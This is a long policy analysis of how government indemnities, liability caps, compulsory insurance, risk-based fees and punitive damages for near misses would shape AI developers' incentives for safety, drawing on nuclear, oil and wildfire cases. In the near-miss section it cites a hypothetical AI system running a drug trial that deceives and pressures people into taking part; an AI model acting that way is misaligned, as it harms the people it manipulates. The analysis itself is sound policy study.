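Victims of the Fukushima nuclear accident are still suing. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that 221 evacuees sought ¥2.9 billion from TEPCO and the state. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about ¥90 million, roughly 3 per cent of the claim. The court did not order the state to pay, finding that stricter regulation would have been unlikely to prevent the accident.

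In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO directors to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, then about $95 billion, for failing to prepare for a tsunami. They could have paid only a tiny fraction of this, so they were even more judgment-proof than the company. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the directors could not have foreseen the tsunami, and the shareholders who had brought the case appealed. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the four on criminal charges.

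The managers of all three companies therefore lost much less than the owners did. Losing a job as chief executive is a real punishment, and an indemnity would not have prevented it, since Hayward would surely have had to leave no matter who paid the damages. But the punishment is about as large for a $10 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one, so while it gives managers a reason to avoid disasters, it gives them little reason to limit how bad a disaster is.

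An indemnity would have made much more difference to BP's owners, because the law forced the company to pay most of the $65 billion they lost. Investors at first expected an even larger loss, and BP's market value fell by about half within ten weeks before partly recovering. BP still had plenty of customers.

BP and PG&E both caused disasters even though recent accidents had shown them how expensive and embarrassing one could be. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people five years before the Deepwater Horizon spill. When PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, the company was on probation after criminal convictions over a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. These cases can't show how often such experiences make companies safer, because prevented disasters are rarely reported. They do show that legal costs, bad publicity and fear of ruin are sometimes not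 enough, even when damages add to the pressure.

### Expecting a rescue

A company that expects the government to rescue it already has the unwritten indemnity mentioned earlier and pays nothing for it. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard".

Suppose the company with $50 billion thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government would save its shareholders after the $1,000 billion accident. Its expected loss if the accident happens falls from $50 billion to $20 billion. A safety programme that halves a 1 per cent yearly risk is then worth $100 million a year to the company instead of $250 million. A written indemnity would remove only that remaining $100 million, so it weakens incentives less when companies already expect a rescue.

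This works only if the rescue leaves shareholders with something. If the government paid only the $950 billion that the company could not, the owners would still lose everything and have as much reason as before to be careful. TEPCO's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within a few months, which would have disappointed any investor who expected the state to protect shareholders. The company's lenders did much better. Lenders who expect such protection charge risky companies less interest and have less reason to monitor them.

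Trout names two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers. A disaster must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the government must think it cannot do without the industry. Trout considers the first condition met and the second increasingly likely, since both main American parties treat AI as important for the economy and national security. Help might also come indirectly, through cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services that the company never pays for.

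A public backlash would make a rescue less likely, as Trout points out, but Japan rescued TEPCO despite one. It shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, yet it kept the company in business, partly because TEPCO still had to supply Tokyo with electricity and clean up its plant. Most AI companies would be easier to replace, because customers could switch to a competitor's model. A company that ran a government's only AGI project would be much more like TEPCO. Even then, the government could take over the company and keep the models running without giving the old shareholders anything. If the government announced this plan in advance, and investors believed it, the expected rescue would do little to make them careless.

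### Legal fees and disclosure

Legal fees can be large compared with damages when litigation drags on. The RAND Corporation estimated that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion on asbestos claims by 2002, including about 45 cents on their own defence for every dollar they paid to claimants and the claimants' lawyers. But asbestos produced hundreds of thousands of separate claims over several decades, and the proportion would probably be much smaller after a single huge accident. A $2 billion legal bill would be only 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion in damages.

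Legal fees deter a company only if it pays them itself. Liability insurance often covers lawyers as well as damages, and a government indemnity can do the same. In an earlier example, halving a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident was worth $120 million a year to a company that would also spend $2 billion on its defence. That value would fall to $20 million if the government paid the damages and the company paid its lawyers, and to zero if the government paid for both. Legal fees could therefore motivate an indemnified company to take cheap precautions, but not expensive ones.

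If the government paid claims but left the company to pay its own lawyers, the company would want to settle every claim quickly, because a trial would cost it money and a settlement would not. The government would then have to control settlements itself or risk paying claims that the company could have defeated.

A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that a company would rather hide, and that evidence can cost the company far more than the original claim. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. The court ordered DuPont to hand over its files, which showed that the company had known for years about the dangers of a chemical used to make Teflon. The farmer's lawyer passed the evidence to federal regulators. DuPont paid them $16.5 million in 2005, and in 2017 it and a former subsidiary agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims.

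An indemnity leaves victims free to sue, so a company might still fear this kind of disclosure. But disclosure usually stops when the parties settle. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer. Trout recounts that the case began to reveal damning information about how the owner ran the plant and how the manufacturer checked its work. Other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, and they abruptly did. An AI company with an indemnity could likewise use public money to settle a case. If the project were secret, the government might also persuade a court to keep the project's records out of the case.

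### When one accident hurts every company

The other nuclear companies wanted the Three Mile Island case settled because people might blame all of them for what it revealed. The accident brought tighter regulation and slower growth for the whole American industry. Fukushima had a similar effect in Japan and helped anti-nuclear movements succeed as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

An AI disaster could do the same to AI developers. Suppose five equally large companies would each lose $200 billion in value if any one of them caused a catastrophe. For a company with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing it, a programme that halved the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to the company and $5 billion to the industry. This incentive is much stronger than the $250 million from liability for the company with $50 billion, and an indemnity would not remove it. But it leaves out the other four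 companies' losses and the harm to everybody else. Each company would gain from letting the others pay for safety. It would also have less to protect if it expected a careless competitor to ruin the industry's reputation anyway.

Reputation would reward safety if customers left a company that caused an accident for a safer one, but to do that they must be able to tell which companies are careful. Trout thinks ordinary users can already compare chatbots' everyday reliability fairly well. Business customers find it much harder to judge how a complicated system might fail, so an accident is more likely to make them distrust all developers.

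American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. It inspects plants and gives their owners report cards. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once forced out two senior executives of a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the system unusually effective and attributes this partly to the government's power to close a plant if peer pressure fails.

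The companies had good reason to police one another before the accident, because since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of any catastrophe at another company's plant. But they would have to pay only after a catastrophe, and they did not start policing one another until after the accident. AI developers could share information about risks through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear institute. Competitors would have to trust each other with embarrassing information and avoid breaking antitrust law.

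## What an indemnity takes away and what it leaves

The terms of a government indemnity determine how much a company still has to fear from lawsuits. Under a full indemnity, the government pays every claim from the first dollar. Other indemnities leave the company to pay the smaller claims, stop at a fixed sum, or exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

Suppose the company with $50 billion faces two possible accidents. One would do $1,000 billion of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The other would do $5 billion of harm and has a 4 per cent chance. A single safety programme would halve both risks. Without an indemnity, the programme saves the company

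0.005 × $50 billion + 0.02 × $5 billion = $0.25 billion + $0.1 billion = $0.35 billion

a year. With a full indemnity, it saves the company nothing. If the government pays only the damages above $20 billion, the company loses $20 billion in the large accident and still pays for the whole of the small one, so the programme saves it

0.005 × $20 billion + 0.02 × $5 billion = $0.1 billion + $0.1 billion = $0.2 billion.

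### The first losses and the last

The $20 billion works like the deductible on a car insurance policy. The table compares it with other ways of dividing the damages.

| What the government pays | Saving from the large accident | Saving from the small accident | Value of the programme per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| Everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
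| Only damages above $5 billion | $25 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| Only damages above $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Only damages above $50 billion | $250 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| Only the first $20 billion | $250 million | $0 | $250 million |

An indemnity that starts at $50 billion preserves the whole incentive, but shareholders would still lose everything in the large accident, so a company that refuses dangerous work for fear of bankruptcy would go on refusing it. If the indemnity starts at $20 billion, the company survives the accident with $30 billion. That may persuade it to take the work, but it also reduces the incentive by $150 million a year. The indemnity would then lead the company to drop the programme only if the programme cost between $200 million and $350 million a year.

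A ceiling on the indemnity has the opposite effect. If the government pays only the first $20 billion, the company still owes $980 billion after the large accident and loses everything, so it has as much reason as before to prevent that accident. But it no longer has any financial reason to prevent the small one. Victims of the large accident would recover only $70 billion, or 7 percent of their losses.

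Some indemnity laws also require a contractor to buy whatever insurance is available. If the company had to insure the first $20 billion, and its insurer checked its safety and charged accordingly, the programme would cut its premium by about $200 million a year. GAO reports that insurers look at a defence contractor's past losses, and that contractors with worse records may pay more or get less cover, but past losses are little help with a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is more hopeful and, drawing on the nuclear industry, expects insurers of AI catastrophes to model the risks, monitor developers and advise them on prevention.

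### Whose misconduct counts

Most indemnities exclude some deliberate wrongdoing. A company acts only through its people, so the contract has to specify whose wrongdoing counts. The US Navy had a long dispute over this after contractors asked it for indemnities in December 2021 and June 2022. One request covered a new hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, and the other covered that missile and the Tomahawk as carried on Virginia-class submarines.

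The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), withdraws cover only when wilful misconduct or bad faith by a contractor's "principal officials" causes an accident. These are the people who run substantially all of the business, all of its work at one site, or a separate major industrial operation. Even then, the contractor loses cover only for the government's own claims and for damage to the contractor's own property. On that wording, the government would still pay the claims of injured outsiders. A different clause, for research contracts, also withdraws cover for outsiders' claims, but again only when senior managers are at fault.

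Navy officials told GAO that these clauses did not hold contractors sufficiently accountable. The Navy wrote stricter ones for three of the four contractors. These withdrew cover for any claim caused by wilful misconduct, intentional fraud or bad faith, and extended the exclusion to "operating officials", including those who review and sign off finished work. One clause for the hypersonic missile also excluded deliberate wrongdoing by employees at any level, including subcontractors' employees.

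Air Force lawyers thought that excluding junior staff's misconduct from an indemnity could defeat its purpose. A contractor might then face a catastrophic loss because of one employee's actions, and its collapse could harm national security. This is a fair objection to an exclusion that applies to every employee, since even a well-run company cannot prevent every dishonest act. It is weaker against an exclusion that applies only to the people who sign off the work. At an AI company, someone who falsified a model's safety test results might well rank too low to be a principal official. The company would then keep its full cover under the standard clause, although better supervision might have prevented the fraud.

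The Navy could not use its new wording with the fourth contractor, which was working on the missiles carried by submarines. The two sides instead agreed on terms similar to an insurance policy with a deductible. For each accident, the contractor would pay the first $1 million of damages and anything above $1 billion, and the Navy would pay the rest. This arrangement applied only when operating officials had caused the loss through wilful misconduct, intentional fraud or bad faith, and the contractor's aviation insurance did not fully cover it. If principal officials were responsible, the contractor had no indemnity.

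The $1 million share is too small to matter much. If the company with $50 billion had to pay only the first $1 million after either accident, the safety programme would be worth $25,000 a year to it (0.025 × $1 million). The $1 billion ceiling matters far more. If the Navy's whole arrangement applied to all claims against the company, the company would still lose everything in the large accident and pay about $4 billion in the small one, so the programme would be worth $330 million a year, only $20 million less than without an indemnity. But the Navy's contractor had this exposure only for deliberate wrongdoing. It presumably had ordinary cover for accidents caused by honest mistakes, so the arrangement gave it a reason to supervise its staff but little reason to design safer missiles.

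Any exclusion for misconduct has this limitation. Suppose one accident in ten involved misconduct that a court could prove, and the safety programme was as likely to prevent those accidents as any others. If an otherwise full indemnity excluded them, the programme would be worth a tenth of $350 million, or $35 million a year. The exclusion might even discourage managers from looking for problems, because it is hard to prove that someone deliberately ignored a danger they never heard about.

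Exclusions can also hurt victims, who must then rely on whatever the company can pay. A government could avoid this by paying the victims itself and recovering what it can from the company. California's wildfire fund does this, within limits, when a utility has acted imprudently.

### Lawyers, supervision and records

ACUS recommended in 1988 that, before agreeing to an indemnity, agencies consider whether the contractor would still have reason to work safely and defend itself properly in court, and how the indemnity would affect their own supervision of the work. An agency that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to watch the contractor closely, which could replace some of the pressure that the indemnity removes. That reason is weaker if the money would come from a special vote in Congress rather than the agency's own budget.

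A contractor has no financial reason to fight a bad claim if the government pays for both its lawyers and the damages. Energy Department contractors can recover only the legal costs that the Energy Secretary approves, which gives the government some control over how they defend nuclear claims.

An indemnity also tends to cover the claims that do the most to deter carelessness. Grad (1990), in *Contractual Indemnification of Government Contractors*, the study behind the ACUS recommendation, notes that the defence for contractors who follow the government's specifications can already block claims about the design. Many of the remaining claims allege that the contractor departed from the specifications or failed to warn of a danger, both of which contractors can usually avoid. This defence might not often protect an AGI contractor, because nobody yet knows how to write a detailed specification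 for a safe AGI. The contractor would then depend more on an indemnity, which would cover its own design mistakes.

ACUS also wanted agencies to report every indemnity claim and payment each year, and the government to keep a list of all contracts with indemnity clauses. But in 1998 Congress repealed the Defense Department's duty to report indemnities to it. GAO found in 2024 that the department's components still kept no standard records. Researchers therefore cannot easily check whether contractors with stricter terms are more careful.

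The Energy Department's negotiations had a similar weakness. GAO's *DOE Management* (1993) found that the department negotiated indemnities with its cleanup contractors one at a time, without first checking whether a company needed one and without limiting the possible cost. Some contractors got better terms than others, and people had already filed more than $5 billion of environmental claims under existing contracts. For its own cleanup work, the Environmental Protection Agency sensibly planned to offer an indemnity only if too few qualified companies bid without one and it could link the shortage to the lack of an indemnity.

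### Reactor owners and government contractors

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, companies that own commercial reactors buy insurance and share larger losses with one another, while contractors that run the US Energy Department's nuclear sites have a full government indemnity. Congress extended both arrangements to the end of 2065 and, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), raised the contractors' cover for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

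The table's insurance cost comes from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| | Commercial reactor owner | Energy Department contractor |
|---|---|---|
| First losses | $500 million of private insurance for each site | The government |
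| Larger losses | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | The government |
| Limit on liability for one accident | About $16.3 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Most the company pays in damages | About $166 million for each reactor it owns | Nothing |
| Yearly cost of cover | About $1.1 million for an average site with one reactor | Nothing |

Above either limit, Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences, which in effect makes them strictly liable. But they can spread the shared payments over more than six years.

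Because the owners share large losses equally per reactor, an owner has little extra to fear from an accident at its own plant. If an accident does $10 billion of damage, insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the rest at $100 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed pays the same rate as everyone else. A company with 20 reactors could owe up to $3.3 billion after the worst accidents, but that amount depends on how many reactors it owns, not on how safely it runs them.

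Sharing the losses should encourage reactor owners to police one another, but Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, considers this "far from proven". It argues that American reactors have had enough near misses since Three Mile Island to suggest that any self-policing is not very robust.

A reactor owner has much more to lose from the destruction of its own plant than from the shared payments. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident by one in 10,000. It spares the public $1 million a year in expected damage but saves the owner only $10,000 a year in expected shared payments. If the accident would also destroy an uninsured plant worth $5 billion, the precaution saves the owner another $500,000 a year. An Energy Department contractor would get neither of the owner's savings, because it pays no damages and the government generally owns the plant.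 The contractor might lose its contract and future fees, but those may be worth only a few hundred million dollars.

The contractors' indemnity is also unusually broad. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), it applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It covers anyone else who might be liable for an accident in the United States, including people who have no contract with the department. When Congress wrote the law, a Senate report gave the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor, in which case the government would pay the damages the airline owed. This makes claims much simpler for victims, who do not have to work out which company was at fault.

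### How much the cap is worth

Critics call the limit on reactor owners' liability a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger accidents. Estimates of what the limit is worth to owners also help show how much deterrence it removes. Without the limit, a precaution that prevented all of these larger accidents could save an owner at most the cost of insuring against them.

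In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that, after Congress raised the limit in 1988, the subsidy was worth $21 million a year for each reactor. They inferred this from the premiums that owners paid for their existing insurance. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report in *Capping Environmental Liability* that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the policies as covering only accidents that caused less than $160 million of damage, when they covered the first $160 million of damage from any accident. The correction reduced the estimate to $2.3 million.

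The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* later used safety studies instead of premiums and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. That figure is hard to reconcile with the accident it describes, which would do $500 billion of damage and happen about three times in every 100 million years, an average of only $15,000 a year. But it also argues that the subsidy would be small even if the true risk were ten times its estimate.

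None of these numbers is reliable. Heyes says this of the estimates based on premiums, including his own, in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Regulation, 2002). Those estimates assume that insurers know the true risk of a catastrophe, but the problem is "symmetric ignorance", meaning that nobody knows it. Insurers know even less about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a government should not expect to learn the value of an AGI indemnity from their premiums.

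The estimates also leave out some of the lost deterrence, because they count only damage above the limit. Below the limit, an owner pays about 1 per cent of the shared losses for each reactor it owns. Taxpayers do not pay for that sharing, so it is not part of the subsidy, but it still gives the owner less reason to be careful. Heyes and Liston-Heyes add that the limit, like bankruptcy, removes the incentive to stop a very large accident from getting worse.

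### Whether nuclear operators became careless

No American reactor accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Regulation may explain this good record, since the NRC can order an owner to fix a reactor or shut it down, however little the owner fears lawsuits. All the large commercial reactors have the same regulator and the same liability rules, so researchers can't compare them with similar American plants that have no liability limit.

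Heyes found almost no hard evidence on whether the limit makes reactors less safe, but argued that a company protected from liability will be tempted to cut corners wherever regulators leave it a choice. In the 1990s, the City of Toronto and others went to court to challenge Canada's much lower limit on nuclear liability. The economist Ralph Winter testified in the case that an Ontario Hydro memo showed the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for alternatives to spending more. Winter was sure that limited liability made accidents more likely, but could not say whether the increase was 13 per cent or 35 per cent.

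There is better evidence that owners respond to the loss of their own profits. An article published by the LSE (2014) reports that American reactors produced more electricity after price deregulation without becoming less safe. It suggests that owners improved maintenance because a safety incident could shut a plant for months and cost them its profits. Utilities whose prices were based on their costs may have had a weaker incentive. Both groups had the same protection from liability, so this is not evidence about indemnities. But an AGI contractor whose costs the government reimbursed would be more like those utilities than like an owner that loses money whenever its plant is shut.

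The Energy Department maintains that its indemnity makes contractors safer. It points out in its report that indemnified contractors must follow its nuclear safety rules and can face penalties for breaking them. Congress could impose the same rules and penalties without an indemnity, so this does not show that the indemnity itself helps. The department argues more convincingly that without an indemnity, the best companies might refuse the work, leaving it to companies with less to lose. If the choice were between an indemnified company with $230 billion and an unindemnified one with $100 million, liability would do little to make either more careful, and the richer company might well be more competent.

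The contractors' safety record does not show how the indemnity affected safety. The department paid for a $375 million settlement with landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant, who said that plutonium had escaped from it. In 2019, a subcontractor accidentally broke open a radioactive source at the University of Washington, and the accident cost about $150 million. The main nuclear insurer refuses to cover the department's existing sites, citing their troubled operations and contamination. But much of that contamination dates from the early years of the weapons programme, when work was highly secret and safety standards were looser or absent. Commercial reactors never operated under those conditions, so comparing them with the contractors cannot isolate the effect of the indemnity.

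An AGI contractor would not automatically receive these generous terms, even at an Energy Department laboratory, because Price-Anderson covers only nuclear accidents. The Department of Energy's *950.7101 Applicability*, a contracting rule, says that when the department indemnifies a fixed-price contractor for other risks, it should normally pay no more than the insurance the contractor would usually carry. A more likely model is the standard clause that the Navy thought too lenient. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2020) shows that this clause is already in the contract for one government-owned laboratory. The government would have to define the AI risks it was covering and could negotiate the other terms. It could make the contractor pay a substantial first share of any damages or charge a fee that rose with the danger, though it does neither with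 its nuclear contractors.

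## Proposals to make operators bear risks beyond their assets

The safety programme in the last example would be worth $5.1 billion a year to society. Halving the 1 per cent chance of the $1,000 billion accident saves $5 billion, and halving the 4 per cent chance of the $5 billion accident saves another $0.1 billion. The company with $50 billion gains only $0.35 billion from the programme, even without an indemnity. Several lawyers and economists have proposed closing this gap by charging the company for the danger before an accident happens, or by charging someone else who could influence it.

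### Compulsory assets or insurance

Governments often require people to have enough assets or insurance to pay for an accident before they can drive, carry hazardous waste or build. Shavell compared minimum asset requirements with insurance requirements in a 2005 paper.

A minimum asset requirement works mainly by keeping out the poorest operators, who would take the least care. It also stops some projects worth their risks, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the harm an operator could do. If the government set the minimum at $200 billion, the company with $50 billion would have to raise another $150 billion or give up its project. If it raised the money, the programme would be worth $1.1 billion a year to it, about three times more than before. But a new company would struggle to raise that much, so the rule would also protect established companies from competition.

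Insurance can do more, provided the insurer can see how careful the company is. Suppose the law required the company's assets and insurance to total $1,000 billion, and consider only the large accident. If the insurer could see the programme, it would lower the premium to match, and the company would gain the full $5 billion from adopting it. Otherwise, the insurer would charge about $9.6 billion a year whether or not the company adopted the programme. After paying that, the company would have only about $40 billion left to lose. The programme would then be worth about $200 million a year to it, compared with $250 million without insurance, so the requirement would make the company less careful.

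Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can be better than an asset requirement even if insurers cannot observe how careful operators are, as long as care makes little difference to the risk. This is because the premium would still discourage projects that were not worth their risks. Shavell also mentions the opposite policy, banning liability insurance so that operators who fear ruin stay exposed to it.

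*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Some legislators would instead let developers choose and pay private auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their customers. But an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money. Fire insurers backed the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down.

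Weil accepts that premiums would hardly reflect the worst risks. An insurer that could pay $20 billion would go bankrupt after a $1 trillion accident, as would the company it insures, so it has no reason to charge for the other $980 billion. Weil would leave those risks partly to public oversight, but expects precautions against smaller losses to help with them too. The essay's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards and containment failed, and the same failures could lead to a much worse accident.

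### Whether insurers can judge the risk

Insurers have already tried to make companies safer against hackers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers mostly failed and will find many AI risks even harder to reduce. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

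Insurers also relied on questionnaires to judge a customer's security, partly because they feared that closer inspection would drive customers to competitors. They usually based premiums on revenue or industry, so a company saved little by improving its security. Some insurers provided lawyers who kept evidence about an attack out of later lawsuits, which reduced damages without making anyone safer.

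Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require precautions such as a second form of identification at login. Trout adds that premiums based on a company's size still discourage it from doing too much of a dangerous activity. This is true, and Shavell makes the same point about insurers who cannot observe care, but such premiums give a company no reason to test a model more thoroughly.

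Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, while the latest government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Evidently, insurers can judge some new dangers well with very little data. But serious reactor incidents were common enough to check the estimate within a few decades, which won't be possible for an estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar AI accident.

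Trout would like AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would have a direct interest in making every member safer. Trout's 2025 paper recommends that the law require developers to insure only against catastrophes. It also recommends barring a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, which would be a poor check on its parent. A mutual could still pay no more than its members and reinsurers could afford, so the worst accidents would remain uninsured.

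*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that private insurers cover the first losses from an AI catastrophe and the government cover the rest. It notes that a government promising this in advance can ask for something in return. If it asks for nothing, the promise is the same as the free indemnity above $20 billion in the earlier example, which cut the company's incentive from $350 million a year to $200 million. Charging a fee can reverse that reduction.

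### An indemnity with a fee

In a 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government indemnify AI developers and charge them according to the danger they create. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to take part, since a judgment-proof company would not buy the cover by choice. In the example, a fair yearly fee for covering losses above $20 billion would be $9.8 billion (0.01 × $980 billion).

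The table shows what the company would pay in an average year if the government set the fee equal to the damages it expected to pay. Trout would charge the fee for each training run, but the example uses a yearly fee for simplicity.

| | Damages the company pays | Fee for cover above $20 billion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | $0.4 billion | $9.8 billion | $10.2 billion |
| With the programme | $0.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
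| Saving | $0.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |

The programme is now worth $5.1 billion a year to the company, exactly what it is worth to society. This indemnity therefore strengthens deterrence, giving the company more than 14 times as much incentive to adopt the programme as it had with no indemnity. Victims would also receive full compensation.

If the company could buy more programmes at $100 million each, and each halved the remaining risks, it would buy six. The fee would then fall to about $153 million a year. With the fee, the programmes and the damages it still expected to pay, the project would cost the company about $760 million a year. The project would cost society the same amount, so the company would go ahead only if the project was worth its risks.

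A fee can deter a company even from risking human extinction, because the company pays it in advance and no one has to survive the disaster to collect it. A government agency would have to decide how much weight to give extinction when setting the fee.

Trout would spend the fees on public purposes, including safety research, with a matching rule that favours projects several developers support. If one developer gave a project $4 million, the government would add nothing, but if four gave $1 million each, it would add $12 million. Matching should help because developers otherwise have little reason to pay for research that their competitors can use.

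### Setting the fee

The government would need to know roughly how large the risk was and whether the company had adopted the programme. The next table shows how the incentive changes when the government lacks this information.

| Arrangement | Value of the programme to the company per year |
|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0.35 billion |
| Free indemnity above $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Fee that stays the same whether or not the company adopts the programme | $0.2 billion |
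| Fee that falls with the programme but assumes a tenth of the true risk | $0.69 billion |
| Accurate fee | $5.1 billion |

The fee could do good even if it were badly wrong. If the government thought the catastrophe was 30 times less likely than it was, the programme would still be worth slightly more to the company than it would be with no indemnity. An overestimate could stop a worthwhile project or make the company spend too much on safety. But a fee that ignored precautions would make the company less careful than it would be with no indemnity, even if the fee accurately reflected the average risk.

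Trout's scheme may have this fault. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for their government indemnity, because these depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave its owner no reason to run it safely. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A company could lower that fee by training a smaller model, but not by testing the model better or guarding it more closely. The paper also mentions individualised fees, which the scheme would need in order to reward the programme.

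The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It couldn't pay them for being right, because the catastrophe may never happen. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the experts predict on average that 20 per cent of the group will put the yearly risk above one in 1,000, but 35 per cent do. Those 35 per cent earn a bonus. Experts should expect to earn more by answering honestly, because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will therefore expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This reasoning works only if experts expect most of the others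 to be honest too.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk in the survey. Trout suggests paying them enough to outweigh that incentive, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A developer could then still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating their risks, which Trout thinks would help stop developers from agreeing to give low estimates. Trout would also fine collusion and have independent experts far outnumber developers. These measures would help keep answers honest, but most respondents would know little about what was happening inside each company. Their honest estimates could still be wrong, and if nobody knows the risk, they will be guesses.

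Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They prefer liability because a court decides after the harm, when it knows more. But in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that every programme for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is. This includes Weil's own proposal, so the difficulty of measuring risk is a stronger objection to setting a precise fee for it than to charging a fee at all.

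### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging a developer for catastrophic risk when its system causes a smaller accident. If the accident could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Nobody wanted the system to do this, and the developer could not have been sure that a system that deceives people would do so little harm.

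*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages owed to one victim:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total harm the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the smaller harms.

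Suppose releasing the system created a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm, N, is $1 billion. The smaller harms come to $50 million, and one victim's injuries are worth $1 million. That victim receives another $20 million if precautions against the injury would do as much as average to prevent a catastrophe (EP equals EA), or another $10 million if they would do only half as much.

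The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil's Noema essay compares 1,000 near misses per catastrophe with ten. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, 1,000 near misses would carry about $1 billion each in punitive damages, which the company with $50 billion could pay. With ten, each would carry $100 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and relies on the formula to limit it. If the developer halved the smaller harms to $25 million but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages for a $1 million injury would double to $40 million, so its total punitive damages would stay the same. But if it eliminated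 the small failures, it would pay nothing, and there would be no small failures to warn others of the catastrophic risk.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, whereas the victim above would receive 20 times. In Philip Morris v. Williams, which Colby (2008) discusses, the Court also held that the constitutional right to due process prevents a state from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Those people include nearly everyone a catastrophe would have harmed.

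Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make these changes themselves, but that legislation might satisfy the Constitution by giving companies clear notice of what they could owe. Such notice would answer a company's complaint that a penalty was unexpected, but it doesn't obviously address the ruling about people outside the lawsuit.

Trout objects that juries' estimates would vary so much that companies might spend money on lawyers rather than safety. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average. That is true only if the company can pay every award. If juries were equally likely to award nothing or $80 billion, the average award would be $40 billion, but a company with $50 billion would pay only $25 billion on average.

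### Competitors and investors

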